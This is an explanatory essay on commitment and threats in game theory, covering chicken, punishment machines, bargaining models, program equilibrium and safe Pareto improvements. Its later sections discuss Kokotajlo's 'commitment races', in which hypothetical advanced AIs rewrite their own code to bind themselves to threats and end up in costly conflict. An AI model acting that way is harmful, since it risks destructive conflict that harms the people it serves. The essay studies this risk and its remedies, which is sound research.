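The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejected Gauthier's step from a rational intention to a rational act. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so Lewis judges each on its own merits and sees no inconsistency in calling the intention right and the retaliation wrong. On this view, Anna may have been right to resolve to go straight in a game of chicken, but if she sees Ben still coming and can swerve, she should.

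Derek Parfit took a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. As with the machine, he has good reason to use the drug and doesn't need a theory that makes his later behaviour rational.

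Lewis considers another argument on Gauthier's side. A person cannot create an intention just by muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice. They would have to give themselves a desire to act on it, and acting on it might then count as rational because it would satisfy that desire. Lewis replies that if the new desire clashed with everything else the person wanted, acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense.

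Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he proposed that a person should carry out a plan only if she can still expect to do at least as well as she would have done without it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. A failed threat does not pass, because if Ben keeps coming, Anna loses 10 by going straight, and she would have lost only 1 by giving way without making the threat. On Gauthier's revised view, resolve can therefore support promises and self-control, but not the kind of threat a driver makes by throwing away the steering wheel.

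Lewis also doubted that nuclear deterrence required anyone to intend useless revenge. After an attack, a commander could not know how much of his country was left, or whether a counterattack might still protect it by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. He might rightly decide to launch one. Lewis thought that an intention to strike back only when it was right, backed by a large arsenal, was frightening enough to deter an enemy. If he was correct, a machine that retaliated regardless would add little deterrence and might kill millions when a commander would rightly have held back. This argument depends on his judgement that Soviet leaders were cautious and easy to deter.

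### Resolve has to show

Even if Anna can rationally carry out her threat, she gains nothing from it unless Ben believes she will. Gauthier recognised this, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only when precommitments ensure the defender will carry out the threat.

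Ben should swerve even if he is unsure, though, as long as he thinks there is more than about an 18 percent chance that Anna is resolute. The same reasoning applies to the autopilot whose off switch might fail.

But irresolute drivers also have a reason to look resolute. Suppose that ten drivers in a hundred are resolute, and nine of the ten look it. If half of the other ninety can fake the look, 54 drivers look resolute but only nine of them, or one in six, are, so Ben should go straight. If only a fifth of the others can fake it, the proportion rises to one in three and he should swerve. Whether Anna's resolve makes Ben swerve therefore depends partly on how good other people are at pretending, which she cannot control.

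A machine can convince an opponent who doubts a person's resolve, provided the opponent can see how the machine works. Anybody can check that a steering wheel is missing. A complicated weapon is harder to inspect, so a government with a long record of carrying out its threats might be more believable than a new machine. People who only want to bind themselves have no opponent to convince, so their resolve can be private. The objection that a resolute person doesn't need a machine is therefore stronger against automatic savings plans than against automatic threats.

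### Punishment without a punisher

A machine might also have a moral advantage, because nobody has to decide to hurt anyone after the threat has failed. In *The Doomsday Machine*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1980) imagined a satellite that detects every crime and reads the criminal's state of mind. It spares anyone who acted by mistake, under duress or with another recognised excuse. It disintegrates every other offender, even for deliberate overparking, and no official can stop it. In his example, the law forbids only clear violations of other people's rights, and everyone knows about the satellite.

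Most people Alexander asked thought it excessive to hang pickpockets, so they might also object to the satellite. He then imagines a burglar writing to the owner of a castle with a moat. The burglar says that he will try to get in the first time the castle is empty, that he cannot swim, and that his death will be the owner's fault unless the owner drains the moat. Alexander expects most readers to agree that the owner may leave the moat full. He argues that the satellite is no different, because in both cases someone knowingly sets off a deadly hazard by doing what he has no right to do.

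Alexander concludes that a threat made to prevent wrongdoing need not be in proportion to the wrong. But the person threatened must have no right to do the act that triggers the harm, and he must have had adequate notice. On this view, a criminal who goes ahead has been treated fairly, even though he made a bad gamble.

It is less clear whether the argument covers punishment by people. Alexander imagines the castle owner coming home to find the burglar in the moat, under attack by crocodiles that the owner could call off with a whistle. He leaves open whether the owner has to blow it. One objection to harsh punishment by people is that the punisher still controls the outcome, so the harm comes from his choice rather than the criminal's gamble. Another is that criminals will expect mercy and so underestimate the risk, which makes the gamble unfair. Alexander notes that if these objections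 are sound, they give people an incentive to hand punishment to machines.

Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, also argued from imaginary devices, but to justify punishment in general by deriving the right to punish from the right to threaten. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, sets out the argument. People would have the right to protect themselves with devices that mechanically identify and punish lawbreakers. Using such devices is morally equivalent to setting up a system of punishment, so people have the right to do that too.

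Cogley replies that the devices leave out the choice that makes punishment hard to justify. Once someone has programmed a device, it harms offenders without any further decision, so its users foresee the harm but do not intend it, whereas a judge who sends a person to prison does intend to harm him. This is a serious objection to reasoning from machines to judges, though Cogley may be too generous to the machine's users, who deliberately arranged for it to harm offenders.

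Nino (1986) makes a similar point against Alexander in *Does Consent Override*. In ordinary punishment, judges and prison wardens act voluntarily after the offender does, and their acts are closer to the harm than his. The offender's choice to take the gamble therefore cannot make him solely responsible for the harm.

Other critics question whether a warning can justify so much. Alexander quotes Alan Goldman's objection that a society may not cut off thieves' hands merely because it warned them that it would. Daniel Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, also finds it far from obvious how threatening to harm someone helps justify harming her once she ignores the threat. By contrast, Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, points to police officers who threaten to shoot a fleeing suspect. Killing a person presumed innocent just to stop him running away would be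 excessive, yet the threat seems legitimate, and in at least some cases so does carrying it out.

Cogley also defends the limit that Alexander wants to remove. On his account of self-defence, someone who creates a danger may have to bear the harm instead of his victim, but the harm must be proportionate. Nobody may kill an attacker to avoid having an ear flicked. Cogley also distinguishes using an existing danger, as when someone moves his rose bushes to an island surrounded by sharks, from creating one, as when someone builds a shark-filled moat.

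These replies suggest that automation removes the decision to retaliate from moral judgement but puts more weight on the decision to build the machine. If the castle owner would be obliged to blow the whistle if he still had it, he needs a good reason to throw it away beforehand. He might have one if keeping it would encourage attacks on innocent people. But he would still have to ask whether the protection was worth the deaths, and preventing overparking plainly would not be. Lewis's method of judging each act separately leads to the same question. When a machine retaliates, there is no second human act to judge, so all its expected harm counts in deciding whether to build it.

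That harm includes mistakes and cases the builder did not intend to cover. Alexander mentions speed bumps, which damage the cars of reckless drivers but also those of people justifiably speeding to get someone very ill to hospital. A police officer could let the latter through. Alexander's satellite would spare them too, but only because he stipulates that it recognises every excuse and justification.

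## What happens when both sides bind themselves

Anyone who builds a machine to carry out a threat has to consider that the other side may be building one too. In chicken, Anna and Ben might each pull off their own steering wheel before seeing whether the other has done the same.

### Two loose steering wheels

Suppose Anna and Ben each decide whether to throw out their steering wheel before the game starts, without seeing the other's decision. Then they look at each other's cars. If only one wheel is gone, the driver who still has one swerves. If both are gone, they crash. If both drivers still have their wheels, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each.

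| | Ben keeps his wheel | Ben throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps her wheel | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| Anna throws it out | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Choosing whether to throw out the wheel is another game of chicken, in which throwing it out takes the place of going straight. It has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other doesn't, and one in which both randomise. Suppose Ben throws out his wheel with probability *q*. Anna's average payoff is 1 − 11*q* if she throws hers out too, and −0.1 − 0.9*q* if she keeps it. In the equilibrium where both randomise, these averages are equal, so *q* is 1.1/10.1, or about 0.109.

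The drivers can now crash in two ways. In about 1.19 percent of games, both throw out their wheels and crash. In about 79.4 percent, both keep their wheels, and one in a hundred of those games ends in a crash, which adds 0.79 percent. The total crash rate is about 1.98 percent, nearly double the 1 percent of the original game. Each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.198.

Committing to go straight helps Anna only if Ben is very likely to yield. Let *r* be the chance that he doesn't, whether because he has bound himself, missed the signal or has no room to turn. If Anna commits, her average payoff is 1 − 11*r*, which beats the −0.1 she gets in the mixed equilibrium only if *r* is below 1/10. The limit given earlier was higher, about 18 percent, because Anna's alternative there was to swerve and lose. If the payoff from a crash is −*C*, the limit is 1/*C*, so when *C* is 1,000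 Anna needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure that Ben will yield.

Ben throws out his wheel 10.9 percent of the time, which is above the limit, yet Anna still sometimes throws out hers because she can no longer expect −0.1 from keeping it. The risk that Ben has thrown out his wheel lowers the value of keeping hers to −0.198, the same as the value of throwing it out. Both drivers would gain if a mechanic welded both wheels in place, though each would prefer to be the only one with a removable wheel.

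Further chances to commit make things worse. If the drivers also get earlier chances to throw out their wheels, and can look at each other's cars after each one, then with ten chances in a row the expected payoff in the randomising equilibrium is about −0.80 and the chance of a crash is about 8 percent. As the number of chances grows, the payoff approaches −1, which is what a driver gets by giving way.

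### Demands that do not fit together

Negotiators can ask for any share of what they are dividing, so they have more ways than drivers to avoid a collision. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave the first formal account of why they may still fail to agree. Two negotiators announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then either sticks to the demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing. A politician is in this position when she announces a demand before she knows how angry her voters would be if she dropped it.

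*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies the model so that a negotiator who backs down loses either nothing or more than everything at stake. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 100 units, and each has a 20 percent chance of facing the larger loss. Ben asks for 50. Anna could also ask for 50 and be sure of getting it, but she asks for just under 67. The table shows what she gets.

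| | Ben can back down (80%) | Ben is stuck (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna can back down (80%) | 58 | 50 |
| Anna is stuck (20%) | 67 | 0 |

The 58 comes from the rule that when both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left over. Ben will back down if he can, because he can't tell whether Anna is stuck, and conceding is still just worthwhile when she asks for 67. Anna averages 56, more than the 50 she could have had for certain. Ben is also tempted to ask for more than half, so they cannot both be content to ask for half. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of getting stuck is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

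In this model a commitment fails when the person who made it finds that they would lose little by backing down. In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, as Dutta describes it, each commitment instead has a fixed probability of failing, regardless of what the person who made it would prefer by then, and both sides end up demanding everything.

Suppose a commitment costs a little and holds 80 percent of the time. If Ben commits to demanding 50, Anna has no reason to pay for a commitment, since she gets 50 anyway. But if she won't commit, Ben should commit to demanding all 100. She then gets something only when his commitment fails. If they split the 100 evenly when neither is bound, she averages 10 without a commitment and 18, less the small cost, if she also commits to demanding everything. Both therefore commit to demanding everything, and they deadlock 64 percent of the time.

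Anna fights back because Ben's commitment might fail. If it were certain to hold, she would gain nothing by matching it, and he would win without a conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarises the finding in similar terms: mutual aggressive commitment may be unavoidable when the parties can attempt it only before they negotiate and cannot be certain that it will succeed. When both sides have a commitment device, one that works most of the time may therefore be more dangerous than one that always works.

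Dutta objects to the fixed probability. He thinks the two sides usually find out how much they would lose by backing down before they have to decide whether to do it. In 2011, for example, the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose by conceding, and the government backed down.

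When the costs of backing down can take any value in a range and both sides see them almost exactly, a larger demand makes the other side more likely to hold out, because it leaves them less to accept. If both sides face the same cost, either both hold to their demands or the side with the much larger demand backs down, so each would rather have made the smaller demand. Dutta finds that disagreement then disappears, and that it also disappears when the costs are separate, as long as high costs are likely enough. Dutta's later *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* also ties the strength of a commitment to the size of the demand, and finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

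The difference between these models matters for automation. A politician compares the other side's offer with the cost of backing down, so the more her opponent demands, the less likely she is to back down. A machine that gives way only when it malfunctions is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's devices, because its chance of failing doesn't depend on how much either side demands. If so, handing a bargaining position to a machine removes a penalty for large demands that helps human negotiators avoid deadlock.

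### Stubborn opponents and delay

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models negotiators who have no commitment device but can pretend to be someone who never gives in. A few negotiators really are that stubborn. They demand a fixed share, accept any offer at least as good and reject all others. Everyone else can imitate them, but an imitator's commitment lasts only until conceding seems better to him.

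The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Jonathan Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) give formulas for a simplified version. Suppose a union and a firm are dividing 100 units during a strike, and one negotiator in a hundred is truly stubborn. Each side demands 60, so conceding gives it 40, and each day of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 1 percent. A negotiator who isn't stubborn loses 0.4 by waiting another day and gains an extra 20 if the other side concedes, so he is willing to wait only if the chance of a concession that day is at least 2 percent. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate of exactly 2 percent a day.

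Half of such strikes last more than about 17 days. After about 230 days, only stubborn negotiators are still holding out. The chance that both sides are stubborn and never agree is 1 in 10,000. A reasonable negotiator on either side can expect only 40 of the 100 units, so delay destroys about 20, even though almost everyone eventually settles.

Small differences in patience change this a great deal. If the union loses half as much from each day of delay as the firm does, there is a 90 percent chance that the firm gives in immediately. Abreu and Gul also consider what happens when stubborn people become very rare and negotiators can choose among many postures. Delay then disappears, and each side's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which it loses from waiting, so the union would get about two-thirds. This conclusion is more hopeful than Crawford's, but it depends on each side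 being able to stop pretending to be stubborn at any moment.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, found a similar war of attrition among negotiators whose commitments are real but wear off at random and can be replaced. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and settle when one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. For negotiations among more than two parties, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule, because a majority can leave out a member who has committed to an unreasonable demand.

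People who could commit against each other in a laboratory did better than many of these models suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants play an ultimatum game over 12 euros, in which a rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both players first chose a minimum share at the same time, and the software enforced it. In theory, proposers should not have committed at all and responders should have demanded 10 euros, but both sides tended to commit to about half. In the late rounds they wasted almost nothing, while pairs who played without commitments were still losing money to rejected offers.

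The software in this experiment guaranteed that commitments would hold, which removed the temptation that Ellingsen and Miettinen identified in 2008. Participants also had an obvious outcome to agree on, an even split. Drivers in chicken have no such outcome, because both swerving is not an equilibrium.

### Racing to commit

If committing first is an advantage, an agent has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this pressure could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. He was writing about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, however unjust, because it doesn't consider how the situation came about. Concern for reputation restrains this behaviour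 when the stakes are low. For example, even this kind of agent would refuse to hand over its lunch money if it expected that giving in would invite more bullying.

In Kokotajlo's account, an agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because it will then adapt to it. This can happen even if the agent is no slower by the clock. Thinking longer would lead to a better commitment, but it also gives an agent more time to find out what others have done. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a shared pot grow. Both gain if they keep going, but each does better by stopping just before the other would.

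*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that bind themselves early to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Because of this difference, they go to war when they meet years later.

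These standards often agree, but not always. Suppose Anna and Ben divide 100 units and Ben has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Anna 67 and Ben 33, because she can use twice as much as he can. If each commits to the standard that favours them, together they claim 117 units, and each regards the other as the bully.

One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do so by changing its own code. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she could have made any threat credible. He also expects that some AIs will be harder to retaliate against than people are. He thinks the race is dangerous partly because machines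 can easily keep commitments. He was not certain the problem was big, and described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

### Whether sensible agents would race

Committing first helps only if the other side gives way. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing $10, and Ben considers $5 each to be fair. If Anna commits to demanding $6, Ben can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so she expects less than $5 however early she committed. Ben can apply the same break-even rule in chicken. If he goes straight slightly more than one time in ten when Anna has removed her steering wheel, she would do better to keep it and play the mixed equilibrium.

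This policy leaves Ben worse off if Anna has already thrown out her wheel. He then gets about −1.9 on average, instead of the −1 he would get by swerving. The policy helps him only if she foresaw it and kept her wheel, in which case he gets −0.1. If drivers who do not foresee the policy always throw out their wheels, Ben can expect to gain from it only if he thinks there is more than about a 50 percent chance that Anna will foresee it. A policy of always going straight against drivers who have thrown out their wheels is riskier. He crashes whenever Anna fails to foresee it, so he would have to be more than 91 percent sure that she will.

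The reply that sensible agents won't race therefore depends mainly on how well they predict each other, but also on whether they have similar ideas of what is fair. In the example with 67 and 50, Ben would accept Anna's demand slightly less than 75 percent of the time. Refusing at random is far better than going to war every time, but Anna and Ben would still fail to agree in over a quarter of cases.

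In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds the arguments he examines for this unconvincing and overconfident. His caution seems right, given how much the odds above change with Anna's foresight. Highly intelligent agents may be better at predicting others but may also be harder to predict.

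Another proposal is that agents should reason updatelessly. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it learns anything about its situation, and follows that policy whatever it learns later. It resembles McClennen's resolute chooser in this respect. If Ben is updateless, he can discover that Anna has thrown out her wheel and still go straight as often as his policy requires. He has no reason to fear what he may learn, so he can take the time to find out what she has done.

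Kokotajlo thinks updatelessness can make the race worse. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent that sees the advantage will want to do it as soon as possible. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so each must decide how long to think before it binds itself. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad he couldn't make the resolution hold.

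Updatelessness solves part of the problem, because others have little to gain from making commitments to exploit an agent that ignores them. But an updateless policy can only be as good as the beliefs used to choose it. If Ben greatly overestimated how many drivers would foresee his refusals, he may keep crashing into drivers who never thought about him. Two updateless agents can also start with different ideas of fairness and collide just as Kokotajlo's AIs do, because each follows the policy that looked best to it at the outset and has no reason to reconsider when they meet.

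### The claim that the problem is easy

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that agents don't have to hurry to commit. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The post considers agents too far apart to communicate, which learn about each other by running simulations. Such an agent can choose its own commitment before simulating the other, so it has nearly as long as it likes to think.

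The post then proposes a rule for two agents that divide a pie without seeing each other's demand. If each asks for 49 percent, both get it. If each asks for 51, they take 50 each and then punish each other. Each destroys anything the other holds above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Because each agent's punishment increases the other's, they end with 47 each. The extra half point is meant to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could ask for 70 in the hope that the other had asked for only 30, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

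This rule limits the damage from small mistakes but not from large ones. If both agents demand *D* percent, the same calculation leaves each with 200 − 3*D* percent. When both demand 60 percent, each gets 20 percent, and when both demand two-thirds, they destroy the whole pie. According to the post, however, superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands well. The rule then depends on those guesses, and it is hard to see how an agent can make them safely. To choose a compatible demand, an agent has to predict the other agent, but an accurate prediction may reveal the commitment it was trying not to see.

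The post's author soon acknowledged this difficulty. On 13 April he gave the solution only a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent might imagine the other too accurately by accident. Three days later he reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its policy and give way to anyone who had become completely inflexible without anticipating that exception. This would avoid some crashes without encouraging anyone to become inflexible to exploit it. But if agents reason this way, those who commit without thinking win again. He now claims only that his rule stops a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

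A commenter on the post argued that refusal can still work because it punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible. If exploiters often disguised themselves as agents that had always been inflexible, others would grow suspicious and refuse all such agents, and the disguise would stop working. This is plausible where many agents meet and have time to adjust their expectations. In a single encounter, two powerful agents would have to make that adjustment by reasoning about each other, which requires the same mutual prediction as before.

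The argument about time is stronger for the distant agents in the post than for rivals who share a road or a border. A driver can put on dark glasses, but the other car keeps getting closer while he thinks. Governments watch each other's weapons programmes continuously, and an adviser who recommends waiting has to explain what happens if the other side commits first.

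## Programs whose commitments depend on each other

Two drivers who throw away their steering wheels crash because neither commitment depends on what the other driver does. An automatic mechanism can prevent this by signaling which driver should give way, or by binding each to swerve provided the other does too. Automation can thus make restraint credible as well as threats.

### A traffic light for chicken

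The simplest such mechanism is a traffic light that tosses a fair coin before each game and shows one driver green and the other red, with both able to see the result. Since the best response in chicken is always the opposite of what the other driver does, each driver does best by obeying the light as long as the other does. Obeying the light is therefore a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each driver wins half the time and they never crash, so the average payoff is 0, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

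If each driver can see only their own signal, the light can also show both of them red, the signal to swerve. Suppose it does this nine times in eleven and otherwise picks one driver at random to go straight. When Anna sees red, the chance that Ben has green is exactly 1/10, just high enough to make her obey. The drivers then tie and win in the same proportion as in the mixed equilibrium, but without the crashes.

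The light works because obeying it is in each driver's interest, not because it binds them. It therefore could not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the signal. The light also doesn't have to be fair, so whoever sets it decides how often each driver wins. If it showed Anna green nine times in ten, both drivers would still do best by obeying, but Anna would average 0.8 and Ben −0.8.

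### Programs that read each other

A program can bind its owner and take the other side's commitment into account. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He supposed that each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which compares itself with the other player's program before it acts. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Others had described the same program before him, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper.

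In chicken, the corresponding program swerves if the other program is identical to it and goes straight otherwise. The table compares this matching program with two simpler ones, which ignore the other driver.

| | Ben: always straight | Ben: always swerve | Ben: matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: always straight | −10, −10 | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Anna: always swerve | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Anna: matching | −10, −10 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

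If both drivers submit the matching program, both cars swerve. A driver who submitted something else would face a car going straight and get −1 by swerving or −10 by not swerving. Both swerving is therefore an equilibrium here, unlike in ordinary chicken.

Among these three programs, the matching one always does at least as well as "always straight", so a driver who is ready to throw away her steering wheel loses nothing by making an exception for a copy of her own program. But the old equilibria remain. If Ben is sure that Anna will submit "always straight", he still does best by submitting "always swerve".

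### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. Anna can hold Ben to −1 by going straight, but no lower, because he can always swerve. The same is true for Ben. Programs can therefore support any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, as long as it gives each player at least −1. Each program needs an input that identifies its car. If the two programs are identical, each plays the part assigned to its car. If they differ, the program goes straight as a punishment.

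One such program makes Anna win every time, and another makes Ben win. The theorem also covers a program that randomly goes straight about 32 percent of the time when it meets its copy. With that program, the cars crash in one game out of ten and each driver averages −1, but neither driver can do better by being the only one to change programs.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result for two players. In Tennenholtz's model each program randomises separately, which rules out some agreements. Suppose two players each choose to fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they took turns to relinquish, they would average 5 each, but with separate randomising the most they can both average is 3.125. Kalai and colleagues let the two commitments run a joint lottery.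 For example, each player's commitment device could contain a random number, and the two numbers together could determine who relinquishes, so neither player controls the result.

Commitments can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The same thing happens in chicken if Anna commits to copying Ben and Ben commits to doing the opposite of what she does. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment instead of the action that results from it. An advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor could publish.

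The commitments in their model are voluntary, because a player can decline to use one and play the original game, and the other side's device cannot detect in advance what she will do. The device can also be a person. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. If the lawyers know each other's types, both spouses do best by hiring flexible ones. A program has an advantage over a lawyer because the other side can read it, whereas a lawyer's type depends on what other lawyers believe.

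### Which program to submit

Since programs can support many outcomes, the players may disagree about which one to choose. Suppose each driver can either insist on the outcome in which they win or submit a program that accepts whatever outcome the other driver offers. If both insist, they crash. If only one insists, that driver wins, and if both accept, both cars swerve. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, with insisting in place of going straight.

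Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) make this a general criticism of folk theorems in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. To agree on one outcome, the players may first have to agree about what would happen without an agreement. If Anna and Ben both expect to win at chicken, each expects a payoff of 1, so neither will accept a coin toss worth 0. A driver who expects to lose may also claim to expect a win to get better terms.

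### Programs that are alike but not identical

A more practical weakness of the matching program is that a single extra space in Ben's copy makes the two programs different, and both cars go straight. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria very brittle. A mismatch that would only prevent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma causes a crash in chicken, and each player loses 10.

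One repair is for each program to look for a proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) introduced FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A chicken version would swerve only if it could prove that the other car will swerve. When two such programs meet, each one's proof seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect neither to find a proof.

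They do find one, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If there were a proof that both programs swerve, each program would find it and swerve, so the statement that both swerve would be true. The programs' logical system can therefore prove that if this statement has a proof, it is true. Löb's theorem shows that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both cars swerve.

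A real program cannot search for ever, but Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that programs still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a fixed length, as long as that length is large enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a computer to check results of this kind line by line. They also settled what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. This had been an open problem, so even two very short programs can be hard to predict.

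Another repair is to run the other program and see what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. If ε is 5 percent, a chain of simulations between two copies lasts about 20 runs on average before one of them cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

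In chicken, a driver who always went straight against this program would average −9.45. With the standard payoffs, the pair is not an exact equilibrium, because a program that went straight about once in 380 games would gain slightly, by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

These repairs tolerate differences in wording because they depend on what a program does. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a program that simulates and one that searches for proofs can cooperate with each other in equilibrium. Simulation has the advantage of working on programs too complicated to reason about, but it becomes harder with three players. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program that simulates both of the others starts nearly two new simulations for every one it runs, so the number keeps growing unless ε is large.

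### Keeping the demands and softening the crash

None of this determines which driver should win. A safe Pareto improvement avoids that question by changing how the players bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask whether players who each send a representative can give the representatives new instructions that are certain to help everyone.

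Making the crash less harmful may not help. Suppose both cars have emergency brakes that stop them just before a collision, so that two drivers who go straight lose 2 each instead of 10. The drivers will now take more risks. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes straight half the time, so they need the brakes in one game out of four. Each averages −0.5, worse than the −0.1 they averaged without brakes.

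The brakes do help if the drivers behave as though a collision still meant a loss of 10. Each then goes straight one time in ten, as before, so they need the brakes once in a hundred games and the average payoff is −0.02. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes the idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to "bargain as if the costs were the same". Anna and Ben could do this by handing their cars to programs instructed to treat a braked collision as a loss of 10.

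Each owner would be tempted to cheat. If Ben's program goes straight one time in ten and the brakes limit Anna's loss to 2, she can average 0.7 by always going straight. The programs therefore have to be able to check each other's instructions. Even then, an owner who knows about the brakes may choose a more aggressive program. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the other side to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands, but it has not settled exactly how to define that condition.

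Sauerberg and Oesterheld deal with the temptation by changing all the payoffs in proportion. In their example, Ben has a third option, to concede, which gives Anna 8 and Ben 0. He would never choose it without payment, because swerving is always better for him. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6, so both can gain if he concedes and she pays him.

| | Original game | After the agreement |
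|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Anna dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Anna swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Before they drive, each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. A binding agreement then turns the two words into actions and payments. If Anna writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", he concedes and she pays him 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a five in twelve chance of a crash, which gives them −2 on average.

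Every payoff in the right-hand column is half the original plus 2.5, so the relative incentives to dare are unchanged. In both games, each player dares one time in six in the mixed equilibrium, but the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. A player who expected to win still expects to win, and gets at least as much as before.

The method assumes that players treat two games the same way if the payoffs differ only in scale. This is plausible for two programs that calculate, but less so for people, who may treat a loss of 2 differently from a loss of 9. The method also needs a source of extra value, which the standard payoffs don't provide, because the total is already at its maximum of 0 whenever the drivers do not crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can overcome this problem in almost any game where the total isn't fixed, by selling an outsider a contract that pays according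 to what they wrote down.

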